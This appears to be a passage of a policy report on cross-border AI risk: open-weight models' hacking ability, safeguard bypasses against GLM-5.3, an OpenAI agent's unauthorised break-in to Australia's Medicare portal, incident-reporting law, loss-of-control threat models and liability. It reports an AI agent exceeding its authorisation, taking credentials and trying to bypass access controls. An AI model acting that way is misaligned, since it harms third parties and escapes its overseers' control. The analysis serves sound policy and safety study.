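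The evaluators had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get versions with the safeguards on. The table therefore compares ability fairly but understates how useful K3 would be to a criminal without special access to the closed models.

Other features of the tests make K3 look more dangerous than it would be in practice. The evaluators gave the models a foothold in the network. The network had no active defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a route open. AISI and CAISI concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself when someone directed it to. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability is also uncertain because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

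Z.AI's GLM-5.3 followed in August. The company thought the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the model's controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) still got past the controls between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques, all of which failed against Claude models with safeguards. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, and their tests were simulated. But Irregular, an independent security firm, also found the model unusually capable. It completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers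 say* (2026).

The latest assessment is more worrying. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI compared it with Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the first network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Differences this small could easily be luck, so the results support AISI's description of the models as comparable. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

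Neither model got through the hardest network, which two newer OpenAI models had already beaten. The networks again had no human defenders, and AISI cautioned that its results do not necessarily show that either model could break into a well-defended network.

### How far open models trail closed ones

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
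| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Cyber | "Broadly held" since July |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 only | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

The CAISI figures come from matching GLM-5.2, released in June, with the closed models it most resembled. CAISI (2026) judged it similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and similar on cyber to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. Epoch AI instead used an index that combines many benchmarks.

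The difference between public and private test results in *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that some estimates of the lag are too short. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, which may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. This matters less for AISI's estimate because AISI wrote its own tests, but the longer end of its July range depends on a small number of simulated networks.

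The two House chairmen say that it is no longer safe to assume that Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. They are right that the gap is shorter than that, but only by a month or two. The bigger change is that a model a few months behind the frontier can now do much more. AISI saw some of its largest ever jumps in cyber ability in closed models in the spring of 2026, and by the autumn open models had made much of the same progress. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match the best closed models of late 2026 in 2027.

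### Whether the lag gives defenders enough time

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. The argument is that closed models gain a dangerous ability first, and their developers can then share it with defenders before attackers can download something similar. Let L be the lag, a the wait before a defender gets access to the closed model, f the time needed to find a flaw, and r the time until the people at risk have installed the repair. The lag protects those people from that flaw if

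a + f + r < L.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lag is five months, that getting access and finding the flaw take a month each, and that a software company needs another month to write the repair. A bank that installs the repair within a month is protected a month before the lag ends, but a hospital that takes three months to install it is exposed for a month.

In April, Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to its Mythos Preview model, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. People outside the group benefit too, because a repaired browser is safer for everyone who updates it. But nobody in the group is likely to examine a provincial hospital's booking system, so the hospital would need its own access.

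That access can also end suddenly. When the June export directive arrived, Anthropic could not quickly separate foreigners from Americans, so it switched off the two models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. If a defender is cut off for the whole lag, a is at least as long as L, and only other people's discoveries can help.

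Whether a few months is long enough depends largely on how quickly organisations can repair flaws, which is usually the slowest step. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that the immediate problem may be that frontier models find flaws faster than organisations can fix them. If so, giving defenders better models will shorten the time it takes to find flaws but lengthen the queue of repairs.

Attackers do not always need the newest models. The AI-assisted campaigns that Woodward and Rogoyski reviewed in August exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. In their view, AI lets attackers exploit these weaknesses on a larger scale but does not yet get them into systems with sound basic security. Around the start of October, someone broke into several large South Korean banks with a Chinese open-source attack tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according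 to press reports cited by the House chairmen.

Open models are also cheap to run, so attackers can afford many failed attempts. At advertised prices, one full attempt at AISI's 32-step network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was weaker and got less far, but an attacker looking for the least protected of a thousand companies may prefer about seventy attempts with it to one attempt with Opus for the same money.

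The lag helps organisations defend against cyberattacks if they install security patches quickly. It does little for those that have neglected basic security for years, since another five months of warning will probably not change their habits.

The argument is much weaker for biological weapons. AISI tested only cyber ability and says that its results support no conclusions about other abilities. Even if an open model could help a novice obtain a pathogen only five months after a closed model could, that would be far too little time to prepare. People can't be patched like software, and the available defences, such as stockpiling masks, screening DNA orders and preparing to make vaccines quickly, take governments years to build up.

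### Chinese models inside American companies

American companies use Chinese open models because the models are cheap, adaptable and good. The House chairmen studied Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives figures for the first two. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

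Nobody knows how widespread this use is. Airbnb and DoorDash have paid the Chinese developers nothing, so their use of the models does not show up in sales figures. Companies can also rename an adapted model and build it into other products, and their customers may never learn where it came from.

The chairmen compare these models to Huawei's network equipment. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen fear a similar dependence on Chinese AI, and say that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, listing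 the models inside each product, and building American open models. Mark Montgomery, a security expert whom Smalley interviewed, expects companies to ignore security to save money unless someone offers an alternative.

The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A company that has downloaded Qwen can keep running it even if Alibaba never publishes another model, so Beijing cannot switch it off. Airbnb runs its copies on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending customer data directly to China. DoorDash thinks it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, far less than the years the chairmen describe for Huawei.

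Their better argument is that ordinary tests might miss some flaws. A model could behave well in testing and badly in some rare situation, whether by design or by accident, and running it on American servers would not prevent this. That is a good reason to keep poorly understood models out of power grids, wherever the models were made, but a weaker reason to worry about their use in restaurant deliveries. The proposed list of models would also help companies know which products to fix if someone discovered a serious flaw.

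None of this would stop an attacker, who can download the same model regardless of which one Airbnb uses. Restricting American models has a similar limit. SecureWorld's *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding* reports that the security researcher Niels Provos and Saif Khan, who helped design American export controls, have both argued that such restrictions do not slow the spread of dangerous abilities once rivals build comparable open models. The restrictions also leave American defenders with worse tools. The claim that they do not slow the spread seems too strong, because attackers had to wait several months for an open model as good as Mythos 5. But restrictions cannot keep an ability out of reach for much longer than rivals take to build a comparable open model.

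### The case for openness

The June directive is also a strong argument for open weights. A hospital or ministry that relied on Anthropic's two models lost them within days because of a decision in Washington, whereas one that had downloaded a model could have kept using it. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open models to small and middle powers as a hedge, alongside negotiated guarantees of access and shared regional computing. They add that open models are more capable and more politically exposed than people usually assume.

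AISI also lists benefits unrelated to geopolitics. Users can keep their data on their own machines, and the provider cannot change or withdraw the model they have built on. Some safety research, including work by AISI's Model Transparency team, is possible only with the weights. Outside researchers can do much of this research on models well behind the frontier, although results from a weak model may not hold for a strong one.

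Open release also helps defenders, as Fasano and colleagues concede about GLM-5.3. This matters most to those who never had early access to a closed model. A hospital outside the trusted group may be unable to search its own systems for vulnerabilities with an equally capable model until the day attackers can download one too.

These benefits are large for most models, and a government that banned all open weights would lose them for very little extra safety. The case for delay is stronger for a model that could help cause a pandemic, because waiting would only postpone the benefits, while the harm could be irreversible. Z.AI's two-week wait shows that an open developer can choose to delay, though two weeks is a small fraction of the time defenders need.

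China could require a much longer delay by law. If Beijing restricted foreign access to its best models, American companies and dependent states would lose a cheap source of new models, which is why the House chairmen treat this as a threat. The restriction would also make those models harder for attackers to get in every country at once.

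## Autonomous agents that act across borders

AI agents weaken the link between a harmful act and a person who chose it. Someone who downloads an open model still has to use it before anybody gets hurt, and that person lives in some country, usually knows what they are doing, and can go to prison for it. While a chatbot can only explain how to break into a database, an agent may break in by itself, as one step in an innocent task, when the person who set the task isn't watching.

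One task can also involve several countries. A company in California might build the model, a customer in Brazil might run it as an agent on rented servers in Ireland, and the agent might wreck the records of a hospital in Kenya. Companies sold chatbots across borders too, but a person still had to act on the chatbot's answer, and the police where that person lived could deal with them.

The best-documented case happened in Australia in June 2026. It was much simpler than this example, and the agent injured nobody. Even so, the Australian government did not learn of it for almost three months.

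### The Medicare breach

OpenAI had asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The company trains its models on many such questions and expects them to answer from published statistics. According to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model had difficulty finding the information and took actions that OpenAI had not authorised. The model was for internal use only and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products.

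The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands there without an account. It read internal files, retrieved credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records.

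Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
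| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily sweep of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials have been told | 92 |

In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to credentials. Its public apology on 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), included credentials in the list of what the model had retrieved.

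OpenAI also found activity on three other Australian sites, which is harder to classify. Its agents used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system, and the company says it is unclear how much of that information should have been accessible. A public crime-mapping tool in New South Wales gave the model credentials, as it does any browser, and then returned settings and logs. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents tried to bypass access controls and failed. A duty to report "unauthorised access" might cover some or none of this activity. A regulator would want to know about a model that tries to bypass access controls, even if the attempts fail and do no damage.

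### Who had to tell the Australians

When an agent causes harm abroad, up to four parties may be involved, each under a different country's law.

The developer answers to the government of the country where it is based and, for its products, to the governments of the countries where it sells them. Any duty it has to report incidents is to those governments.

**The host**, whose servers the agent runs on, is regulated by the country where its data centre is. It often can't see what a customer's software is doing. Its reporting duties normally concern attacks on its own systems, so they usually don't cover an agent that misbehaves from a rented server.

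The user of an agent is subject to criminal law at home and often to the victim's law too. But hacking offences generally require that someone meant to get in or knew they had no right to, and a user who asked for statistics on skin medicines did not mean for the agent to break into anything.

**The victim** has to notice the attack first. It can then rely on the law and police of its own country, and may have a duty to report it.

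The Medicare breach should have been an easy case of this problem, because OpenAI was both the developer and the user and so had all the information needed to warn Australia. The next table shows how the reporting laws apply to the breach, counting from 12 August, by which time OpenAI had certainly discovered it.

| Law | Latest date for a report | Would the breach have counted? | Who would have received the report |
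|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 27 August | Probably not | California |
| New York RAISE Act | 15 August | Not yet in force, and probably not | New York State |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | 14 to 27 August, by severity | Doubtful | The Commission's AI Office |
| Australian law at the time | None for the developer | Only as an attack that the victim reports | The Australian Signals Directorate |

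Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for the safety organisation Apollo Research, note that California includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report. But the statute counts loss of control only when it causes death or bodily injury, and separately covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into a statistics portal to answer a question probably meets neither test. New York's law follows California's text closely, so the same doubt applies there. EU rules may not cover the incident either, because the model had never gone on the market and the harm happened on another continent.

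Even if the breach had been reportable under all of these laws, the reports would have gone to regulators in California, New York and the EU. None of the laws clearly requires the regulator to pass such a report to the country where the harm occurred. This omission seems to matter more than the differences between their reporting deadlines.

Australia's reporting duties did not fill that gap. Guidance from the Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (CISC) explains that operators of critical infrastructure must report cyber incidents that affect their assets. A 2024 bill, summarised in the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 28, 2024-25*, required businesses that pay a ransom to report the payment within 72 hours. Services Australia may also gain the power to make other organisations quickly disclose breaches involving government identifiers, according to iTnews' *Services Australia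 may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. All of these duties fall on the organisation that suffers the attack or pays the ransom, and assume that it will find out about the attack. In June, Services Australia did not know about the attack, and the company that could have known had no duty to tell the agency.

A 72-hour deadline would have brought OpenAI's email forward from day 83 to day 57, but it would not have shortened the first 54 days, because the deadline starts when the company discovers the incident. It may even give a company a small reason not to look for incidents. OpenAI found the breach only by reviewing what it described as billions of past agent runs. If an agent were doing continuing damage, a duty to monitor it while it worked would help much more than faster notification afterwards.

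The government that receives a disclosure also has to recognise the incident it describes. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also concluded that the government's procedures were good for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise a novel incident like this one.

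### What Australia plans to do

Before the Medicare breach, Australia planned to build on its existing laws, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* describes as the foundation for dealing with AI risks. In November the government announced a dedicated regulator. It would be able to penalise companies that do not notify the government quickly or that refuse independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The legislation is due in 2027.

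Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post drawing on press reports, lists the duties under consideration. One would require security controls during development as well as deployment. This could cover internal models that Australians cannot buy, such as the one that broke into the portal.

Australia can probably enforce such a duty against OpenAI, which wants to keep its Australian customers. A lab with no business there would have much less to lose. The review recommends encouraging frontier companies to do research, training and safety work in Australia, and says this would give the government more leverage. That is a sensible aim for a dependent state, since its inspectors can visit a building in Sydney much more easily than one in San Francisco, but Australia would still be relying on the companies that chose to come.

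The review also suggests protecting companies that promptly report incidents and near misses. Australia already limits how officials can share what a company tells the National Cyber Security Coordinator, so that companies are less afraid to ask for help. A similar protection for AI developers would reduce the risk of reporting an incident, but the planned penalties would increase it. Both can work if companies are punished more for hiding an incident than for the incident itself. If the penalty for the incident is severe and the chance of discovery is low, a company may not report it.

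### Hugging Face and the espionage campaign

In July 2026 the model-hosting company Hugging Face reported an intrusion. A week later OpenAI said its unreleased models had caused it during a test of their cyber abilities (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (CBS News, *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*).

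That time the victim noticed first and went public. OpenAI then reviewed its earlier training runs and found the Australian breaches. The Australian government therefore learned about the Medicare portal breach partly because an unrelated company had been watching its own systems. Without that, the 54 days might have been much longer.

The Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 was different because people deliberately directed Anthropic's coding agent. Hacking laws plainly applied to those people, but a government is unlikely to hand over its own spies, so laws in the victims' countries were of little practical help. Anthropic, however, could cut the spies off from its agent.

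None of these incidents was close to a global catastrophe. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor. The agent seems to have been looking for a figure about skin medicines, and there is no sign that it tried to stay in the system or resist removal. The incidents are good evidence that a leading developer can fail to notice for weeks what its agents have done, but weak evidence about whether an agent could bring down a power grid and keep it down. We also cannot infer from them how common such breaches are, because we know only about those that somebody looked for, found and published.

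### More agents, with more permissions

Data on the use of agents is much poorer than data on the use of AI in general. In a survey published in November 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Gallup found that 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16 percent used it daily. These figures include people who ask a chatbot to tidy up an email, so they are at best a rough upper limit on how many employees direct agents at work. They also leave out agents that a company runs without any employee thinking of it as "using AI". A government could not use a survey like this to learn how exposed its hospitals or banks were to a faulty agent.

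The permissions people give agents matter more than the number of agents. An agent that can read a hospital's appointment list can embarrass the hospital, while one that can change prescriptions can kill patients. Stix and colleagues expect competition to widen these permissions, even if organisations start out careful, because an agent that has to ask before every step is less useful.

They call the result a "state of vulnerability", in which an advanced AI system has, or could get, enough access, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. They compare it to a bomb with its wires and explosive in place, which needs only a trigger. In their account, the trigger is a malfunction. The system may be misaligned, meaning it pursues something its makers did not intend, or it may simply break. Early GPT models, for example, responded to a question about one rare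 string of letters by explaining the word "distribute". Nobody had designed this behavior or knew about it before users found it by chance.

Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems will become more capable, and commercial and military competition will push people to give them wider permissions where mistakes are costly.
2. Some system will therefore eventually be able to cause a loss of control if it malfunctions.
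3. Nobody can guarantee that a system will never malfunction, even if researchers solve misalignment.
4. So a loss of control will eventually happen, unless safeguards keep containing the malfunctions.

The first two steps are plausible, though their timing is unknown, and the third is true of every machine. The fourth is less secure than it looks. Stix and colleagues describe each deployment as a roll of the dice, and repeated rolls make a disaster nearly certain if the odds never change. With a constant risk of 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one disaster in a century is 63 percent. But if the risk starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the total chance stays at about 2 percent however long we wait. Safety therefore requires the risk to fall quickly enough, even if it never reaches zero.

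An agent's good record last year may not be a good guide to its behavior this year because, as Stix and colleagues point out, every change to a system, its permissions or its surroundings also changes the risk. They do not estimate how likely harm is. Their argument is a good reason to keep working on safeguards, but it gives little reason to think that disaster is inevitable.

Stix and colleagues also distinguish three degrees of loss of control by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" causes limited harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. "Strict" loss of control ends in human extinction. The Medicare and Hugging Face incidents were deviations. The paper does not settle which deviations are warnings of something worse.

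Their main remedy is to restrict where an agent works, what tools it has and what it may do with them. This helps dependent states, because a government can set such limits for its own hospitals and power companies without inspecting a foreign lab. These limits don't constrain an agent that arrives from outside, as the one in June did. OpenAI had decided what that agent could reach, and Services Australia had no say.

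### One flaw in many copies

Human employees make different mistakes on different days. Copies of one agent may all make the same mistake on the same day.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals use agents to manage their drug supplies, and each has a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals fail in a typical year, and the others can help. If all 1,000 rely on the same model and the whole risk comes from one flaw in it, there is a 99 percent chance each year that no hospital fails and a 1 percent chance that they all fail at once. The average is ten failures a year in both cases, but only the second could become a national emergency.

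A regulator that looked at one hospital at a time would see the same 1 percent risk in both cases. To tell the cases apart, it would have to know how many other organisations used the same model, including those in other countries. It would not get that information under any of the incident-reporting laws discussed above.

Using many different agents reduces this danger but may create another. *Worse Together* (Paliskara et al., 2026) simulated four settings in which users shared a resource. The group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everybody. We can't use these simulations to estimate the harm in a real setting, such as an electricity market, but they are a reason not to test agents only one at a time. Two agents from different countries may each pass their own regulator's tests and still do badly together, and neither regulator is responsible for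 the combination.

Spreading work across several developers' models protects against a shared flaw but makes agents more likely to work against each other. Which danger is worse probably depends on the job. For managing drug supplies, where a simultaneous failure would be terrible and the agents have little reason to compete, using several models looks better. For agents that all draw on one scarce resource, a common set of rules may matter more.

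### Military agents

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that autonomous cyber weapons are technically feasible and could credibly lead to catastrophe. They attribute the danger to both geopolitics and the nature of cyberspace. A military that fears a rival's weapon has a reason to build one too, and to accept risks that a hospital would not. An agent inside an enemy's network may have to work without contacting its operators. Because networks connect civilian and military systems across borders, a weapon may also spread beyond the systems where its makers deployed it.

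Malicious software has already spread across borders without AI. In 2017 NotPetya, which Western governments attributed to the Russian military, hit Ukraine and then spread to companies around the world. An American estimate put the damage at about $10 billion. Unlike NotPetya, an AI agent might be able to find a new way into a system when the old one stopped working.

This might not escalate into a worldwide collapse. Power and water systems differ, so an attack designed for one may fail on the next. A government also has a strong interest in not destroying its own infrastructure or that of its allies. But that interest protects us only if the government can predict what its agent will do, and the civilian incidents of 2026 give reason to doubt that it can. The EU's and South Korea's AI laws also exclude military systems, so a reporting duty for companies would not reveal a problem with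 those systems. Dubber and Lazar propose political measures, defensive AI, and backups that work without computers.

### Paying for damage abroad

Courts and governments can also make developers pay for the harm their agents do. A company that expects to pay has a reason to be careful wherever the victim lives and whatever its home regulator requires.

Australia is considering a criminal offence of "failure to prevent", which would apply to a company whose model does harm if the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the company intended the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, told reporters that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded", according to Information Age. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare breach, according to press reports that Bot Mutiny collected. The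 AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because he thinks it is almost impossible to fine such wealthy companies enough.

Penalties are harder to enforce across borders. American courts often enforce foreign judgments for compensation but generally not foreign fines. An Australian regulator that fined an American company would have to collect the money from whatever the company owned or earned in Australia, or persuade it to pay.

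A treaty could make the developer's government responsible instead. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a country that launches a satellite must pay for any damage the satellite does on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. In 1978 a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million. A similar rule for AI would give governments a reason to regulate their own labs, since they would have to pay for accidents abroad. But it is usually clear who launched a satellite, whereas investigators might not be able to trace an AI agent at all, particularly one built on an open model. It is also hard to see why the United States or China would agree to pay for damage in other countries.

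The main weakness of liability is that payment comes after the harm is done. Although money can restore a hospital's records, it cannot bring back people killed in a pandemic. After a large enough disaster, the courts that would award damages and the company that would pay them may no longer exist.

The threat of having to pay for a catastrophe also gives companies too little reason to prevent one, because a company can lose no more than its own value. If a company is worth $500 billion and its agents have a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the company's expected loss is only $500 million. A safeguard that costs $2 billion a year and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion a year but the company's expected loss by only $250 million, so the company has no financial reason to buy it.

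In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes making companies pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. If an agent caused a small harm that could easily have been a disaster, the court would add punitive damages to reflect that risk. Weil also proposes compulsory insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check a company's precautions before anything went wrong.

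The amount is hard to set. If courts expect 1,000 near misses for every $10 trillion catastrophe, each near miss should cost an extra $10 billion. If they expect 100, it should cost $100 billion, and if they expect 10,000, it should cost $1 billion. Nobody knows the right number, and a judge would first have to decide whether a break-in at a statistics portal was a near miss. The court would also have to learn of the break-in, which again depends on whether anyone has a duty to tell the victim.

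## Why the same failure harms some countries more than others

Asymmetric vulnerability means that the same AI failure or attack would harm some countries much more than others. When OpenAI disclosed the Medicare breach by email, Services Australia confirmed the flaw within days and the government ordered a review. A country without a cyber security agency could have done much less with the same warning.

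Security analysts often divide risk into three parts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) gives the usual formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

Threat covers who or what could cause harm and how capable they are. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence is the resulting harm. Polio vaccination, for example, greatly reduced the risk by making far fewer people vulnerable, although the virus still exists.

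In the invented example below, three countries each face 20 attacks a year on their power grids. A person-day is one person without power for one day.

| Country | Attacks a year | Share that succeed | Person-days lost per success | Expected person-days lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich and well defended | 20 | 5% | 10 million | 10 million |
| Middle-income and weakly defended | 20 | 30% | 10 million | 60 million |
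| Poor, with few people on the grid | 20 | 60% | 0.5 million | 6 million |

The middle-income country suffers most because it depends on electricity as much as the rich one but defends its grid less well. The poor country has the worst defences but the least to lose. Countries that adopted digital systems faster than they learned to protect them may therefore be in more danger than the poorest ones. Costa Rica may be an example. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that it declared a national emergency because of a ransomware campaign against its government in 2022.

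The Federation of American Scientists treats the formula as a rule of thumb because its three parts affect one another. For example, attackers can change targets. If half the attacks on the rich country moved to the middle-income one, where they succeed six times as often, the three countries' total loss would rise from 76 million to 101 million person-days. But criminals who want a ransom might keep attacking the rich country because victims there can pay more.

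We can't tell how badly a given failure would harm a country from its power over frontier AI or its share of the benefits. The United States has more power over frontier AI than any other country, yet it could lose a great deal if a widely used model failed. A poor country might gain almost nothing from AI and still be in little danger from it. Unequal power and unequal benefits may both be unjust, but they are distinct from vulnerability.

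### Countries that cannot adapt in time

Most safety rules try to control what models can do or who can get them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that this will become harder as models get cheaper to build. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing, and two years later another company offered to match its performance for a tenth of that. The paper argues that societies should also adapt by reducing the harm from a given ability once it has spread.

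They sort the ways to adapt by when each one works. For a terrorist attack on a power grid, they suggest:

- **Avoidance**, which makes the attack less likely, for example through agreements between countries to prosecute the attackers.
- **Defence**, which makes the attack less likely to succeed, for example by using AI to find and repair flaws in the grid's software.
- **Remedy**, which limits the damage afterwards, for example with backup generators in hospitals and rehearsals for restarting the grid.

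Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep identifying new risks, choosing responses and putting them into practice. Many countries have trouble doing this for risks they already know well, which leads to an argument about who bears the cost when a company releases a model:

1. Adapting to dangerous AI takes capable institutions, such as hospitals, emergency services and trusted regulators.
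2. Many countries lack these institutions and cannot build them within a few years.
3. A model released in one country soon reaches the others.
4. Developers and their governments judge a release by how well their own countries could cope.
5. Therefore a release that is safe enough for a rich country may be too dangerous for a poorer one.

The first two claims are hard to dispute. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act on smoking even after people widely understood the harm. The third claim is true of any open-weight model, but the developer of a closed model can refuse customers in particular countries.

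It is less clear that developers judge releases by their own countries' resilience, because they may not consider any country's resilience. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) note in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* that risk assessments before release rely heavily on tests of the model itself. This doesn't help a poor country, because such tests cannot show that it has too few hospitals. Ignoring differences between countries could also make a developer greatly underestimate the harm. If it assumed that all three countries in the table were like the rich one, it would expect a total loss of 30 million person-days instead of 76 million.

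**Some poor countries are less exposed to cyberattacks because they rely less on digital systems.** Where people pay in cash, for example, an attacker cannot stop them from buying food by shutting down an online payment system. Even the least digital countries are still exposed to biological weapons, because a virus can spread through a village that has never had electricity.

**Countries can copy or buy some defences.** Airports around the world adopted similar security checks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, most without having to invent anything. Software repairs are even easier to share. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI's potential to rewrite old, insecure software in safer forms, which could help governments that have too few programmers to do it by hand. But a country cannot copy a nursing workforce, or the public trust that makes people follow advice in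 an epidemic. It can buy some protection from foreign companies, but it then depends on them.

**Delaying access to a model can also harm people.** A medical chatbot may be most valuable where doctors are scarcest. Bernardi and colleagues warn that removing a model's knowledge of virology could hinder the students and scientists who fight disease. A government whose people are dying of treatable illnesses might reasonably accept a riskier model than Switzerland would. This seems the most important of the three objections, because it means outsiders can't conclude that a country would be better off without the model just because the country is vulnerable.

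Weak institutions also make it harder to compensate victims. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, it is fairly clear that the local company may be liable, but the law has not settled whether the American developer is. Private insurance could pay the victims even if that question is never resolved, but in a country with a poorly developed insurance market, many victims might get nothing.

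### Economies with more to lose

Another argument reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that the richest countries are the most vulnerable:

1. Rich countries use AI in more of their economy.
2. Many organisations in those countries rely on the same few models.
3. One flaw can therefore disrupt banks, transport and hospitals together.
4. As a country automates more work, fewer people remain who can do it by hand.
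5. Therefore a failure in a widely used model would do the most damage in rich countries.

*The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) estimates that Luxembourg, the national economy most exposed to frontier AI, is 2.6 times as exposed as Burundi, the least. North America and the region of Europe and Central Asia are each at least 50 percent more exposed than sub-Saharan Africa. These figures concern AI's effects on work and the economy, so they do not translate directly into differences in how many people a failure would kill.

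Experts also seem to associate heavy use of AI with vulnerability. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists, who rated sectors that use less AI, such as farming and hospitality, as less vulnerable. They considered information and national security among the most vulnerable. They compared sectors rather than countries, so the survey supports the argument only indirectly.

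Disruptions can also make one another worse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes how financial trouble can restrict production, failed deliveries can cause shortages, and broken communications can delay the response to both. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, an essay for the research organisation RAND (Jackson, 2026), draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts are tightly connected. Putting fast, unpredictable AI agents into such systems should make accidents more common. Yet in a 2026 survey that Jackson cites, only a fifth of companies already using AI had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

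Jackson concludes that a country could reach advanced AI first and still lose in the long run. In an example with invented numbers, the leader gains $100 billion a year from AI but loses $98 billion to accidents and misuse, netting $2 billion. A second country adopts the technology ten years later and keeps its losses 5 percent lower, at about $93 billion. It nets almost $7 billion a year and overtakes the leader's total net gain just over four years after adopting. Jackson uses the same 5 percent advantage, also only as an illustration. If the losses were small compared with the gains, the head start would matter much more.

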